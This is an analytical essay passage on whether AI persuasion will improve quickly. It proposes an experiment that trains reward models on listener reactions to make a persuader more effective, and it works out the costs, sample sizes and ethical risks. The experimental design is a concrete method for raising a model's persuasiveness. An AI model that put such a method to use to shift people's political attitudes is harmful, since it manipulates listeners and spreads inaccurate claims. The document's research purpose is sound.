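Human persuaders may be easy to beat, so an early AI win over them is compatible with the verification rule. Altman's forecast conflicts with the rule only if persuasion, without good feedback, keeps improving as fast as code. His post gave no mechanism for that, but in the 2025 interview with Cowen he described one way a model might become very persuasive. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from the world, he said, it could subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it.

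A model that learned from its users' reactions would get a huge amount of response data from ordinary use. The verification rule would then also predict faster improvement, so we couldn't tell from a sudden rise which explanation was right unless the developer disclosed what the model had learned from.

### Results that would count against the forecast

The forecast is that AI persuasion will improve at a rate between those of code and uncheckable tasks, and that response data will determine that rate. The table lists five results that would count against this forecast.

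| Result | Account it would favour | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much response data brings no further gain | A limit on listeners | None: nobody has published such a test |
| General training with no reward for persuasion brings large gains | Transfer | Unclear: OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added 3.1 points by undisclosed methods |
| Persuasion grows as fast as code on a comparable scale | Early superhuman persuasion | Mostly against: a rough estimate puts its growth at under half that of code |
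| A task with no usable check improves as fast as persuasion | Transfer | No scores, only impressions, which point the other way |
| Newer models persuade no better than older ones at the same claim count | Transfer, or a limit on listeners | Mixed: claim count explains much of AI's lead over people but little of the reward model's gain |

A failure to gain from more data might only show that the data lacked variety. If all the new conversations came from the same model using the same few tactics, the reward model might have nothing left to learn from them, even though a different persuader could still do better. The result would be convincing if it held for new conversations with varied arguments and for more than one training method.

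It is hard to show that general training contains no reward for persuasion, because developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and people may prefer the reply that convinced them. An open model with published training data would avoid this problem. If several such models each gained 3 points or more in a year from training on mathematics, code and instructions, that would be strong evidence against the forecast, because growth in computation alone should add only about 1 point.

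Persuasion can be compared with tasks that look uncheckable only because their answers arrive late. Researchers could ask each generation of models for business or career advice now, store the answers and score them in five or ten years. Until then, the only evidence is impressions. Karpathy says that models that can rework a 100,000-line program still can't simplify a very small one to his taste, however often he asks. He suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. This fits the verification rule, though he sees no fundamental obstacle and says the labs just haven't done it yet.

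The existing comparison of claim count is between AI and people, but the forecast needs one between older and newer models. Researchers could fix every model's messages at, say, 12 claims and 55 words, and test whether newer models still persuade better. If they didn't, the improvement so far would have come from producing more facts, which doesn't require feedback from listeners.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

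A stronger test would vary the feedback itself and hold everything else constant. Researchers would take one open model and collect 500,000 new conversations between it and paid listeners, using varied instructions so that the arguments differ. From the same starting point they would then build seven versions of the persuader:

- the original model;
- a version with extra training on mathematics and code only;
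- three versions that use reward models trained on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 of the conversations;
- a version whose reward model learned from 50,000 conversations after the researchers had shuffled three quarters of the ratings among listeners at random;
- a version whose reward model learned from 50,000 conversations with all the ratings shuffled.

Each reward model would start from the same open model and choose the best of 12 candidate replies. New listeners would talk with one of the seven versions or have a neutral conversation. They would rate their attitudes immediately afterwards and again six months later.

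The partly and fully shuffled versions are the important ones because they differ from the unshuffled version with 50,000 conversations only in how reliable the ratings are. All three use the same number of conversations and the same amount of computing power and effort, so if persuasion falls when reliability falls, lack of attention from developers can't be the reason. The fully shuffled version is also the control that the 2025 project lacked, because any gain it shows must come from the reward model's general ability to pick good replies.

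A simple model gives a rough idea of what the verification rule predicts:

gain = 1.63 × 2 × √(N / (N + 50,000))

Here 1.63 is how many standard deviations the best of 12 candidates lies above the average, and 2 points is the assumed standard deviation of the true effects. The square root is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true effects, which approaches 1 as the number of conversations, N, grows. The constant 50,000 makes the formula roughly match the 2.3 points that the reward model added to the Llama models. The formula predicts gains of 1.0 points with 5,000 conversations, 2.3 with 50,000 and 3.1 with 500,000.

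Shuffling three quarters of the ratings leaves a quarter of the signal and about the same noise. The value of the data is proportional to the square of the signal, so 50,000 shuffled conversations are worth about as much as 3,100 unshuffled ones (50,000 / 16). The gain should fall from 2.3 points to 0.8. With 500,000 conversations, the same shuffling would reduce the gain less, because the larger dataset would average out more of the noise.

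The table shows what each account predicts.

| Account | More response data | Three quarters of ratings shuffled | Extra mathematics and code | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification rule | Gains of about 1.0, 2.3 and 3.1 points | Gain falls to about 0.8 | Small gain | A small part of each gain survives |
| Limit on listeners | All versions stop at about the same level | Little loss if the model is already near the limit | Stops at that level too | Almost no difference between versions |
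| Transfer | Little gain at any amount | Little gain, as with correct ratings | Largest gain | Any lasting gain comes from general training |
| Lack of attention | Large gains once training begins | Gain stays nearly as large | Small gain | No clear prediction |
| Early superhuman persuasion | Gains keep growing without levelling off | No clear prediction | Large gain | No clear prediction |

Altman's forecast is too brief to determine most of the entries in its row, so the row shows what the forecast would have to predict to compete with the verification rule. A mixed result is also quite possible. Response data might help up to some level and then stop helping, which would support the rule below that level and a limit above it.

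To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.8-point difference between the versions trained on 50,000 and 500,000 conversations, researchers would need about 5,500 listeners for each. The later test would need more. If 14% of a 3.1-point gain survives, the remaining difference between the original model and the most highly trained one is 0.43 points, and detecting it would take about 19,000 returning listeners for each. If listeners return at the same rate as in the expert study, about 69%, each of these two versions would need about 27,000 people at the start. Including the training data and a control group, the experiment would require nearly 590,000 conversations and about £1.6 million in listeners' pay, before the cost of the follow-up.

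### Why nobody may run it

Time and the supply of new listeners are bigger obstacles to this experiment than money. The 2025 conversation project took a little over five months to collect about 91,000 persuasive conversations, and at that pace this experiment would take nearly three years. Many listeners would have to take part repeatedly, and people who have had dozens of conversations with persuasive chatbots may no longer react like everyone else.

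The experiment would also harm listeners. Across the 2025 project, AI made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. At those rates, the experiment would expose people to roughly half a million inaccurate claims about politics. Researchers would normally correct these straight after the conversation, but a correction could undo the attitude change they want to measure six months later. Waiting until then would leave people misinformed in the meantime. Researchers could block false claims before listeners see them, but this would also change which tactics the reward model learns from.

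Ethics committees may approve such work. Review bodies at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute all approved the 2025 project, and its participants gave informed consent. But the aim of this experiment is to make a system as persuasive as its data allow, and publishing the finished reward model would be dangerous. It could make other models more persuasive, even ones small enough to run on a laptop, by choosing among their replies. Keeping it secret, though, would prevent other researchers from checking the result.

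A large AI company could collect the conversations much faster from its own users. It would have to tell them that it was testing ways to change their minds, and it would have little reason to publish a success. If it ran the experiment privately, outsiders might see only a sudden rise in persuasion scores.

Less contentious subjects would remove some of these objections. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted on the University of Birmingham page, gives eating better and dropping bad habits as examples of persuasion used for good. But few people are against eating better, so most listeners would start near the top of the agreement scale and could not move much higher. Charitable donations would be a better subject because many people give nothing at first, although a model trained on donations may not learn how to change opinions.
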